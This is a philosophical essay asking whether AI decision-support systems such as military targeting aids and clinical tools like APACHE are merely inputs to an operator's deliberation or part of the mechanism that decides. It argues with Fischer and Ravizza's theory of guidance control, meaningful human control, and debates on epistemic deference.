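# AI decision support: an input to human deliberation or part of what decides?

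## What is being asked, and what is a "deciding mechanism"?

A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks, scores or filters options while a person, the operator, keeps the formal power to decide. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, hospitals to assess incoming patients, and armies to assess possible targets. The operator can approve, change or reject a recommendation. When the outcome is bad, it may be unclear what made the decision. One approach to this problem uses a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about ordinary human action.

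Suppose a targeting aid uses satellite images, intercepted calls and older records to identify a building as an enemy command post, and recommends it as a target. A reviewer in a military headquarters looks at the recommendation and the accompanying picture, sees nothing wrong and approves. Aircraft bomb the building, which turns out to be a block of flats.

Two people could agree on every one of these events and still disagree about what decided on the strike. One view, the input view, is that the reviewer decided. She had reasons for approving, and the aid's output was one of them, much like a colleague's opinion or a line in a file. On this view, a recommendation is information that the operator's own mechanism weighs, where "mechanism" means the process that actually leads to an action. The other, the joint view, is that the operator and the system together form the mechanism that decides,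 and the reviewer's approval was only the last step of a longer process that ran mostly in the software.

How blame divides between the reviewer, the people who put the aid into service and the people who built it may depend on which view we take. Suppose the reviewer is careful and would have refused at once if anything on her screen had pointed to families in the building. Suppose also that the aid could not register washing on balconies or children at the door, so no such sign could have reached her. If we treat the aid as an input, her deliberation was sound and the fault lay in the information she received. If we treat the aid as part of what decides, we see that the reviewer and aid together would have gone ahead whatever signs of civilian life there were.

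### What an aid delivers

The word "recommendation" can refer to several kinds of output. The simplest is a fact, such as that three trucks of a certain type stood outside the building on Tuesday night. The reviewer still has to work out what the trucks mean. A score is already a partial interpretation, given as a number, say an 87 per cent likelihood that the building serves a military purpose, but somebody must still decide how high is high enough. With a ranking, she learns that the building comes fourth out of sixty, but perhaps not why it ranks above the fifth.

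A shortlist leaves out some of the options. If the screen shows only five of the sixty buildings, the reviewer can reject all five, but she can't compare them with the buildings she wasn't shown. She can only accept or refuse a verdict ("command post, strike"). Products may well mix these forms, and a score with a preset cut-off is close to a verdict.

Whether AI is an input to deliberation or part of what decides may matter even when a person has the last word. Some systems only recommend, and a human must decide whether to go along. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that an operator who gets too little information to assess a recommendation may not know when to step in, and that without this knowledge, we cannot appropriately hold her responsible for stepping in or failing to.

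### Fischer and Ravizza's theory

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that the control that matters for moral responsibility is guidance control. An agent has guidance control when the mechanism that produces the action is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The agent need not have been able to do otherwise, which is surprising, since many people would explain blame by saying that the agent could have acted differently.

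Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, defends the omission by comparing two cases. In the first, a driver steers right in a car that works properly, and could have steered left. In the second, the driver also steers right, but the steering has a hidden fault that would have made the car go right even if the driver had turned the wheel another way. The fault never comes into play because the driver never tries another direction, so the driver guides the second car exactly as the first. Fischer calls this guidance control. He calls the further power to take the car somewhere else regulative control, and he holds that responsibility doesn't require it.

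One might object that the second driver could at least have tried to turn left. Fischer replies with a type of example that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. Somebody stands ready to interfere with the agent's brain at the first inclination to choose differently, but never has to, because the agent makes the expected choice for his own reasons. Even here the agent has some alternative, if only that he might have blushed or frowned and so triggered the intervention. Fischer thinks an involuntary twitch is too slight a basis for responsibility. Critics complained that he was asserting this without argument, and in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) concedes that he has no decisive argument, only considerations that might persuade a fair-minded reader.

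If Fischer is right, a reviewer whose "reject" button never worked, and who never tried to use it, is like the second driver. Her responsibility depends on the sequence that actually led to her approval, so the fact that the strike would have gone ahead anyway does not clear her. A mechanism is whatever produced the decision in that sequence, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge, and Fischer stresses that he means little more by the word than "way".

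Fischer and Ravizza take a middle position on how far the mechanism must respond to reasons. Requiring that the agent would have acted differently whenever there was sufficient reason to is too strict, since it would excuse everyone who sees what they ought to do and gives in to temptation. Requiring only one imaginable situation in which the agent would have acted differently for a good reason is too lax. Fischer and Ravizza instead demand more receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, than reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons recognised.

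Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the definitions with the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. To test her receptivity, we hold fixed the kind of mechanism that led to the purchase and change the circumstances. If she would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, but not a price of $6 million, something is clearly wrong, so testing a single situation is not enough. Regular receptivity requires that the situations in which the agent recognises sufficient reasons to do otherwise form an understandable pattern, and that some of the reasons be moral ones. Weak reactivity requires only one situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. A mechanism with both properties is moderately reasons-responsive.

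The second requirement is so easy to meet because Fischer and Ravizza believe that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many commentators disagree. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) discusses Alfred Mele's case of Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years. He missed his daughter's wedding, though he would have run out of the house if it had been on fire. By the definition, Fred is reactive and so responsible for staying in. Fischer and Ravizza accept this, but add that being responsible means being a fit target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that a fit target may still not deserve blame. Fischer later said he was open to a stricter condition. The same problem arises in decision support, where an operator who would overrule her aid only if it marked her own barracks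 as a target is about as reactive as Fred.

Todd and Tognazzini raise their own objection, which is closer to the reviewer's case. They imagine Tony, who can recognise anyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except the pain of the person he slaps. His pattern of recognition is regular enough overall that he seems to have guidance control. But it seems unfair to hold him responsible, because he could not have recognised the reason that counted. One repair they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against the action.

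Like Tony, the reviewer missed the one reason that counted. On the joint view, the process that decided had the blind spot, so it had the same defect as Tony. On the input view, her own ability to recognize reasons was intact, but she lacked a piece of information. Any excuse she has would then concern knowledge rather than control, since Fischer accepts the traditional view that responsibility requires both.

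Responsiveness is not enough for responsibility, because someone else may have implanted the responsive mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza describe Mary, a firm supporter of abortion rights, in whom a surgeon secretly implants the opposite convictions. Her new outlook is responsive, because she would support abortion if she came to recognise a good reason to. They still judge that she is not responsible for acting on it, at least at first, because she has not taken responsibility for the mechanism. They also describe Judith, who has always been peaceful until scientists implant a strong but resistible urge to violence, and she hits a friend. Like Fred, she would have held back only for something drastic. Yet Fischer and Ravizza hold Fred responsible and not Judith, because his phobia developed in a way that makes the mechanism his own. They admit that the distinction is subtle.

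Taking responsibility, in their sense, means having certain beliefs about oneself, which people normally acquire through a moral education. Fischer quotes its three parts from the 1998 book. The agent must see herself as the source of her behaviour, in that her choices have effects in the world. She must accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of how she uses this power. And she must base this view of herself, in an appropriate way, on the evidence. The second part has caused the most trouble. Philosophers have persuaded Mele's character Phil that nobody is ever responsible for anything, and under this requirement he would escape responsibility merely by believing it. Fischer says he is willing to consider dropping the requirement.

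The agent takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, so she need not do so again with every act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, and who must answer for the result and can't blame the coin. A reviewer who knows that she follows whatever the aid recommends resembles this person, but she may not understand the aid as well as everyone understands coins. If her idea of the aid's reliability comes from a sales presentation, she may satisfy the first two parts and fail the third.

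Responsiveness and ownership together explain the familiar excuses. An addict whose craving is irresistible lacks responsiveness, because no reason would have stopped him. Brainwashing and secret manipulation can remove ownership while leaving responsiveness intact. Ordinary deliberation normally has both, even when the person deliberates badly. A reviewer who reads a screen and thinks about it seems to be deliberating in the ordinary way, since nobody has interfered with her brain.

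### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

All this assumes we can tell which mechanism was at work, but the theory has no general rule for doing so. "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation," Fischer and Ravizza told the philosopher Michael Bratman, who had pressed them on it. They rely on what seems natural in each case. They add two hints: that the agent need not know everything about where the mechanism's inputs come from or how it works, and that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which someone has implanted crucial inputs by direct manipulation or in which electronic manipulation processes the inputs.

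Intuition may be good enough when the mechanism is inside one person's head. With a targeting aid, the two hints seem to support different answers. The first favours the input view, since the reviewer need not know how the software arrived at its answer any more than she knows how her own memory works. The second might seem to count against that view, because a computer processed crucial inputs before she saw them. But Fischer and Ravizza had interference with a brain in mind, and anyone who reads a newspaper also reasons from material that other people have selected. The hints were never meant to settle the matter, and I don't think they can.

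The difficulty is clearest in the test for responsiveness, which holds the mechanism fixed and varies the reasons. If *w* is the state of the world, *A(w)* is what the aid displays in that state, *E(w)* is whatever else the reviewer can see, and *R* is how she turns the two into a decision, then her decision is *R(A(w), E(w))*. On the input view, the mechanism is *R* alone, so we can consider what she would do if a better aid or an alert colleague showed her the contrary reason. On the joint view, the mechanism includes *A*, so the same software must run in every situation we imagine. If *A* and *E* are the same for a block of flats as for a command post, her decision will be the same too, however good her judgement. The pair can also respond to reasons that the reviewer alone would miss, such as signs of civilian life that only the aid picks up.

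Carl Ginet suggested doing without mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as he actually was, responded to reasons. Fischer liked the idea but worried that the same problem would return, because one must then say what counts as the agent as he actually was. The reviewer, for example, actually had that particular software in front of her, and it is not obvious whether this is a fact about her or about her surroundings.

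Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw the boundary widely. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which they say was mainly about processes within one mind, to people and machines together, partly because human thinking already relies on things outside the brain. They want to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Their version of responsiveness is tracking, which requires the whole system, including the operators and the interfaces that support their decisions, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts around it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, also count legal and political infrastructure as part of the system. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background is a small example of failed tracking, however good its results. Veluwenkamp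 adds that the reasons must be facts that really count for or against an action, since the people in charge may have mistaken motives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of ownership is tracing, which requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know the targeting aid's limits but regard its use as the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the aid.

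## Why might a recommendation be only an input?

Doctors who built diagnostic software held a form of the input view years before Fischer and Ravizza published their book. Randolph Miller had worked on INTERNIST-1, an ambitious diagnostic program, and on its more modest successor, Quick Medical Reference. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) wrote that few doctors had accepted such programs partly because early developers had aimed too high.

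In the same year Miller defended what became known as the "standard view" of computer-assisted diagnosis. Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014) restate it in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, writing that even excellent diagnostic tools should supplement a clinician's judgement and remain subservient to it, because they "support decisions; they do not make them". They give two reasons, that the clinician understands the patient better than a program does and that the state licenses clinicians and not algorithms. Clinicians must therefore learn what a tool can and can't do, and must not defer to it automatically. The first reason depends on how good the software is, and Goodman, Cushman and Miller concede that people might not always have the better understanding.

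The standard view is a rule about how doctors ought to use software. A doctor who approves every suggestion without thinking breaks the rule, but this doesn't settle whether the software was part of what decided in her case. To show that it was only an input, its defenders need arguments about what happens when a person acts on a recommendation. There are four main ones.

### Taking advice

A client who settles a lawsuit because her lawyer told her to has still made the decision herself, with the lawyer's advice as one input. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), makes a similar comparison between physicians and expert systems, which are programs that stand in for a specialist's judgement. Patients reasonably trust a well-recommended physician, but they stop trusting him if he turns up drunk and prescribes something bizarre. Kuflik thinks people may defer to a computer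 in the same way, provided they keep what he calls background oversight. This means checking from time to time that the computer still does what they relied on it to do, and no longer deferring to it if it doesn't.

In 1998 Jeroen van den Hoven, who later helped to develop the tracking and tracing conditions, argued that an operator who can't check an expert system and has to act on it quickly is "epistemically enslaved", and so not morally responsible for the disasters that follow. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, answers that by this standard she herself is enslaved to her mechanic, the makers of her power tools and her own glasses. If relying on experts we can't check removed responsibility, we would be responsible for far less than we usually think.

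A human adviser can answer questions about her advice. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review of the medical literature, notes that two experienced physicians who disagree will explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's blind spots, whereas an algorithm can't adequately justify its own reasoning. But some programs have been able to answer questions about their reasoning for decades. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, describes MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It could explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion, and experts found its recommended treatments acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Whether an operator can question an AI adviser therefore depends partly on its design.

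A human adviser can also take some of the blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found in an experiment that when somebody followed advice, observers shifted slightly more responsibility onto a human adviser than onto an AI. The average scores were 37.8 and 35.7 for selfish advice, and about as close for generous advice. Observers did not punish people less for following a human than for following an AI. People may not assign blame as they should, but these results suggest that whether the adviser is a human or an AI matters little to how others judge the person advised.

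One heart patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* rejected the comparison with advisers, saying that an AI's output was not a second opinion, just data like a blood test. This would suit the input view even better, since people don't usually think of a blood test as part of the doctor's mind. However, unlike a blood test, an AI system can recommend an operation.

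In *Moral advice and joint agency*, Wiland disputes the premise that taking advice never joins people together. He argues that an adviser and the person she advises can form a joint agent, much as a conductor is part of the orchestra despite making no sound, at least when the adviser stays available to help and the other person acts soon afterwards. A defender of the input view can fairly reply that Wiland's examples involve people who have taken on a task together, and software has taken on nothing. But this reply only rules out a joint agent. On the joint view, software is part of the mechanism that produces the decision, and part of a mechanism need not be an agent. A lawyer may do nearly all the thinking that leads to a settlement, even though she and her client are two separate people.

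### The power to refuse

The second argument is that nothing happens unless the operator approves. At a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, the international law researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguished decision-making systems, which can connect data processing to the use of force, from decision-support systems, which need a person to turn the decision into action (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). Software inside a weapon belongs to the first group even if a human supervises it. The targeting aid belongs to the second, because the building can't be struck until the reviewer approves and a crew takes off. One conclusion of the summit session was that AI systems "may only ever support" legal and ethical decisions.

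Klonowska's distinction is useful to lawyers and arms negotiators, but it depends on what the software is connected to. An engineer could connect the same target-recognition program to a screen or to a launcher, and it would do the same calculations either way. We can learn from the distinction who carries out a decision, but much less about where the decision was formed. Klonowska herself doubted that anyone can separate the human's influence from the machine's. Moor makes the related point that only one person at a time has the power to make a US president's decisions, though many may have the ability. A reviewer could hold all the power over a strike while the aid supplies most of the ability.

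A person with the power to reject an AI's recommendations may never use it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and they had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than one in fifty decisions. This is weak evidence that their power to reject was empty, because rejecting every action could not save the drone.

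Under Fischer's theory, a reviewer can be responsible even if her "reject" button never worked, which creates a different problem for this argument. A defender should therefore say that the process that led her to approve would have led her to refuse if she had seen a good enough reason. Operators often let bad advice through, but an operator who has never refused may never have had a good reason to.

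Kuflik describes this readiness as mostly passive. A person stays alert to obvious signs that something has gone wrong and only occasionally stops for a thorough review. A pilot shouldn't override a reliable autopilot because he is bored or thinks he could save 5 per cent on fuel, but he should if the plane is heading for the side of a mountain. He may never need to do so in thirty years of flying. Being able to switch a machine off is useful only if the operator is willing to believe that something is wrong. Kuflik contrasts the pilot's case with that of the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave a patient in Texas a fatal overdose. The patient cried out in agony, but the technician denied that he could have been burned.

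### Weighing the recommendation

The third argument fits Fischer and Ravizza's theory most closely. The reviewer weighs the aid's output with the same faculties she uses for a photograph or an informer's story. A change in the output *A(w)* changes her information but not *R*, the way she turns information into a decision.

Rooksby supports this with a distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Believing something means feeling that it is true, while accepting it means deciding to use it as a premise. Suppose an air traffic controller has seen a plane heading for a runway that her system shows as clear. She may still believe that the runway is occupied but accept that it is clear, because the system is usually more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, she can say that deferring to the system was reasonable, but not that it compelled her.

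I think this shows that the controller is still reasoning, but mostly about the system's track record. She has set aside what she saw of the runway, so the output has come close to being a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces her own weighing of the case. That makes it harder to say she is just weighing one more piece of evidence.

Another objection is that software can change how people reason as well as what they know. *Can health technologies be "care optimizers"?* argues that AI decision support moves clinicians away from patients' stories, analogies and the causes of disease, and towards probabilities and patterns. If a doctor used to ask what was wrong with this patient and now asks whether the score is above 0.7, *R* itself seems to have changed. A defender can reply that a statistics course also changes how a doctor reasons, and she still reasons with her own faculties afterwards.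 This reply seems right if she knows about the change and accepts it, but is less convincing if her habits have shifted without her noticing.

The view that a recommendation is only an input is harder to defend for shortlists, because a shortlist removes options before anyone weighs them. Moor distinguishes two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it is only the selection, as when somebody picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, it also includes finding the possible courses of action and evaluating them. If software narrows sixty buildings to five and a reviewer chooses among those, the reviewer makes a decision in the narrow sense, but the software has done much of the finding and evaluating.

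One reply is that everyone chooses from a list that somebody else has partly drawn up. A manager who interviews five candidates still decides whom to hire, even though a colleague read the other fifty-five applications. The drone experiment also seems to support this reply. Participants with two available actions felt about as responsible for a crash as those with six, and only those with a single action felt clearly less responsible. But the AI ruled out only unsafe actions, and the interface greyed them out instead of hiding them, so participants could see what they were. Faas and colleagues themselves say that if an AI left one suitable and one unsuitable action, it would be unreasonable to hold the person responsible.

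The reply works best when the operator knows how the software made the list and can ask to see the rest. Otherwise, the input view explains why she chose the third building over the fourth, but not why the list included a hospital.

### Answering for the act

The last argument is that only the operator can answer for what happened. Kuflik separates six senses of "responsible". A computer can be responsible for an outcome as a hurricane is responsible for a fallen tree, or for a task as the heart is responsible for pumping blood. But moral accountability requires giving reasons, admitting that somebody else's reasons are better, apologising and making amends. Kuflik accepts that a machine might one day do this, and says that excluding it because of what it is made of would be akin to racism. However, he thinks the computers of his time are instruments.

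Many people in medicine still agree that the clinician is responsible for the decision. Patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* insisted that a physician must be responsible for every decision, and the physicians accepted this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found thirteen papers in which responsibility stays with the clinician.

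Yet something can decide without being able to answer for the decision. Fischer and Ravizza count an irresistible craving as a mechanism, though a craving can't answer for anything. The argument also doesn't single out the operator, because the people who made the system can answer for things too. Kuflik gives the "ultimate" responsibility to the designers and programmers, since they chose which factors the computer uses and how it solves the problem. The physicians in the prostate study complained that they had to answer for tools whose design they didn't control. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which is about chatbots, places the user somewhere between a decision-maker and a consumer of advice.

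A defender of the input view can accept most of this. On that view the operator decided, but it doesn't follow that she alone is to blame. If a hiker chooses a path using a faulty map, the choice is the hiker's, but the mapmaker may still deserve much of the blame.

### Which outputs fit best

The input view is most convincing when the system outputs a factual claim and the operator must decide what to do. Rooksby discusses French police officers who shot a driver dead because a computer record wrongly listed the car as stolen. Even if they had to believe the record, it did not recommend any action, and they could have done something less deadly. The targeting aid's report of three trucks outside a building is an input in the same way.

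Suggested actions are harder to describe as only an input. At the session in The Hague, Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, said that people can catch errors when software only describes a situation, but that there is much less of a human buffer when it selects actions. His fellow panellist Jurriaan van Diggelen said that an operator can more easily be critical and catch mistakes when a system sets out the pros and cons of several options than when it shows only the most probable one. An operator shown only one option may have little to consider except whether to trust the system. Rooksby concedes that an operator who receives orders from a system may have no real choice.

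Even a system that only gives advice can gain authority without any change to its software. Kuflik warned that people with no other source of expert advice may come to treat a computer's recommendations as decisions by default.

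## Why might the system be part of what decides?

The joint view starts from cases where people come to treat a computer's recommendations as decisions by default. In such cases, it seems odd to keep calling the recommendations one reason among many. If the software was part of the process that led from the facts to the act, anyone who wants to know whether that process responded to reasons must examine both the software and the person.

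### Beyond one person's head

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their extension of Fischer and Ravizza's theory on an influential school of cognitive science, which holds that human thinking includes parts of the body and its surroundings. They cite *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reason that if this is right, control over one's actions can include artefacts too. And if a machine is part of the mechanism through which people act, Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions can apply to the people and the machine together.

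Most of the argument depends on that last "if", which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not defend at length. They wanted requirements that engineers could design for, and they thought Fischer and Ravizza's theory was a promising start, whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility. Otto's case also fits a decision aid imperfectly. He always has the notebook with him, finds things in it easily and trusts it automatically, and a reviewer might say the same of her targeting aid. But Otto accepted each entry as true before he wrote it down, whereas each output from the aid is new to the reviewer. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this prior acceptance is necessary.

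To explain how people and machines together could respond to reasons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win. While you are out of the room, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him serving for the match and turn off the television. Play resumes later, and he wins. Your belief that he won is true, and you had a good reason for it, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed the same if he had lost. Nozick therefore asks what a person would believe, using the same method, if the facts were different. An officer checking for children at a target needs a method that would report children if they were there and would not if they weren't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition applies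 this test to moral reasons as well as facts.

Nozick's test holds the method fixed, much as Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the mechanism fixed. Because the reviewer's method of finding out about children consists mostly of software, Nozick's test gives the joint view some support. However, a soldier with scratched binoculars also has a poor method of finding out about children, and we would normally say that he lacked information, not that the binoculars helped him decide. The aid is clearly part of how the reviewer learns things, but something more must be true of it before it is part of how she decides.

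### When a recommendation replaces the weighing

The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority offers one possible answer. He holds that a directive from a legitimate authority replaces other considerations rather than being added to them. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in 2012, and defined a pre-emptive reason as "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) explains the view before attacking it. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may still know that she is in a hurry, but this plays no part in her decision. Zagzebski thinks we may treat somebody's word in this way if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working the matter out ourselves.

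Raz defends pre-emption by comparing track records. Suppose that an aid correctly classifies 90 buildings in 100 as military or civilian, and that a reviewer working alone gets 70 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 34 buildings, and the aid will be right about 27 of those. A reviewer who always follows the aid scores 90. If she gives its verdict extra weight but still sides with herself in half of the disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which half, she scores 80. She can match the aid only by letting its judgement replace hers. Zagzebski cites experiments in which a green light flashed 75 per cent of the time and a red one the rest. Rats always bet on green and were right 75 per cent of the time. People bet on green only about three times in four, which gives an expected score of 62.5 per cent if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes.

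Lackey answers that other policies would do even better. In the building example, suppose a reviewer overruled the aid only when she was almost certain. If she did so five times and was right four times, she would score 93. But she can't be almost certain of anything if she has set aside all her own evidence. Lackey makes the same point about absurd advice. Zagzebski says that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey asks how the prescription could strike the patient as absurd if nothing else he knows can count, and remarks that noticing the absurdity "just sounds like weighing". She also points out that someone could follow an expert every time without pre-emption, by weighing the expert's word against everything else and finding it stronger each time.

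Lackey concludes that we should treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with other evidence. Jurors do this when they hear experts from both sides, and there would be little point in having jurors if the experts' word were binding. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is the word of a competent colleague, who gave her no test results. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks she is in no position to assert it as an expert, because she could not answer questions about it. An operator who passes on a machine's conclusion without any supporting information is in the same position.

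This dispute is about how people ought to treat experts. The joint view requires only the weaker claim that people sometimes do treat them as pre-emptive. Lackey does not deny this, and she worries about members of closed groups who believe whatever their leaders teach. In the notation used earlier, the reviewer's decision is *R(A(w), E(w))*. If she treats the aid's output, *A(w)*, as pre-emptive, then whatever else she can see, *E(w)*, makes no difference, and *R* just returns *A(w)*. A fact about the building can then change the decision only by changing what the aid displays. If anything weighed the signs of a command post against the signs of a home, it was the software. Her own reasoning was about whether to trust the aid, and she may have finished it months earlier.

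I find this the best argument for the joint view because it explains why the aid is unlike the binoculars. A soldier using binoculars still has to weigh what he sees. But the argument covers only operators who actually set their own evidence aside, and few people would follow an aid that recommended bombing their own headquarters. Even Zagzebski allows for exceptions like the 4,000 pills. An operator who defers except in such cases only has to catch absurd recommendations, and a block of flats that the software has labelled a command post may not look absurd.

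In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange applies the debate to AI and rejects pre-emption, partly because users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their own reasons into account. He wants them to treat its outputs as contributing to their judgement instead of replacing it. But his rule tells users to defer to a system of proven superiority unless the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The user must watch for these exceptions, but in an ordinary case none of them applies and she does not work out the answer herself, so even Lange's rule leaves much of the routine weighing to the system.

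### From consultation to routine

An operator may come to defer to a system without ever deciding to. In 1992 Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who studied the ethics of computer design, discussed a hospital system called APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which uses measurements of intensive-care patients to estimate their risk of dying. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, a later version gave clinicians these estimates in real time, along with forecasts of patients' length of stay and resource needs.

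Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, takes up Friedman and Kahn's discussion of APACHE, which its designers recommended only as a consultation tool for doctors considering whether to withdraw life support. The designers did not want a "closed loop", in which the system's output would settle the matter. Cummings describes how a hospital might end up with one anyway. As the recommendations keep turning out to be accurate, overworked staff rely on them more and more, until following them becomes a rule of thumb and then the default. Once the staff regard the system as a legitimate authority, the loop has in effect closed, although nobody has altered the software or taken away the doctor's power to refuse. Cummings thinks the system also becomes a "moral buffer", since a doctor can then feel that the computer made the decision to turn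 off the machines.

A good record could make such a system hard to go against. *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* compared doctors' and nurses' daily predictions with those of a computer model based on an earlier version of APACHE. Between 7.7 and 16.7 per cent of the clinicians' predictions of death were false positives, while none of the model's were. Nobody acted on the predictions during the study, but a doctor who knew these figures would have to justify continuing treatment against the model's forecast and would not have to justify following it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a warning against basing life-or-death decisions on the model alone, since such models are imperfect and need constant revision. Cummings adds that doctors generally regard APACHE as good at predicting outcomes for groups of patients,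 but not for individuals.

The APACHE story describes something that could happen, but Cummings gives no evidence that it did happen in any particular hospital. A real case of deference occurred in 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), two other warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the mistake because they believed that the Vincennes's advanced Aegis system gave its crew information that they lacked. The captains were, however, deferring to a crew as well as to a machine.

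### Inputs and verdicts

Dan Summers believes that AI has made this kind of deference normal in war. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026), he argues that earlier technologies affected only the input to a human decision and left people to reach a conclusion at human speed. AI, he writes, "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. He allows two partial exceptions among the earlier technologies. Radar changed how militaries recognise targets, and automated air defences can complete an engagement on their own, though only within narrow limits that people set in advance.

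The contrast is too sharp as history. MYCIN was already recommending treatments for infections in the 1970s, and a forecast that a patient will die is close to a verdict. In Summers's own account of targeting, people also do more than his slogan suggests. In British practice, he explains, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. A lawful strike on a senior commander may still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force that carried it out. Software that labels a building as a command post gives a verdict on one question but leaves the legal and policy questions open. The joint view may therefore be true of identifying the building but false of deciding to bomb it, unless nobody considers those other questions and the label alone settles the decision.

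### Choosing to defer

One objection is that the operator chose to rely on the system, so the decision is still hers, just as the coin-tosser mentioned earlier can't blame the coin.

That seems right about blame, but it doesn't identify the mechanism that made the decision. The coin-tosser's deliberation explains why he let the coin settle whether to sell his house, but not why he sold it instead of keeping it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a drunk driver who is responsible for a crash because, while sober, he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. That choice makes him responsible, but it didn't steer the car. An operator's decision to defer to the software can likewise make her responsible for what follows, even though the software largely determines the decision in each case.

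Often the choice to defer is not entirely the operator's either. Many aircraft carry a system that swerves to avoid collisions, and the standard policy is to defer to it in a split-second emergency. A pilot may overrule it, for instance, when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overruling that aircraft's system. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot ought to check beforehand whether the equipment will let him do what he should. But the pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check.

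### Where the mechanism would end

If the software is part of what decides, it is hard to see why the people who wrote it are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that software embodies the intentions of its developers, their managers and their clients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to count as under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even if it does not always respond to its operator's. Including so many people does little harm for their purpose, which is to find out whether anyone has control. But it tells us little about what decided on a particular strike, because the answer would include the engineers, the satellite company and parliament.

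A defender of the joint view can distinguish between what shaped the decision-making mechanism and what operated within it when the decision was made. The reviewer's parents and instructors shaped the way she reasons, but they took no part in approving the strike. Similarly, a programmer who left the company two years ago helps to explain why the aid computes what it does, but took no part in that day's computation. This distinction excludes most designers, but not an analyst who labelled that morning's images by hand, since the aid's output depended on the analyst's judgement about that building. I think the defender should accept that result. Militaries have long made decisions through chains of people, and it would be strange if adding software meant that only the reviewer and the aid counted.

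The other worry is that influencing a process is different from being part of it. Bad lighting in the headquarters may affect what the reviewer decides, but we wouldn't call the lamps part of her decision. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made this objection to the extended mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about technology in general. Artefacts influence what people do but do not determine it, and people often use them in ways their designers did not foresee. For example, a search engine's ranking affects which pages we read, but we still choose among them.

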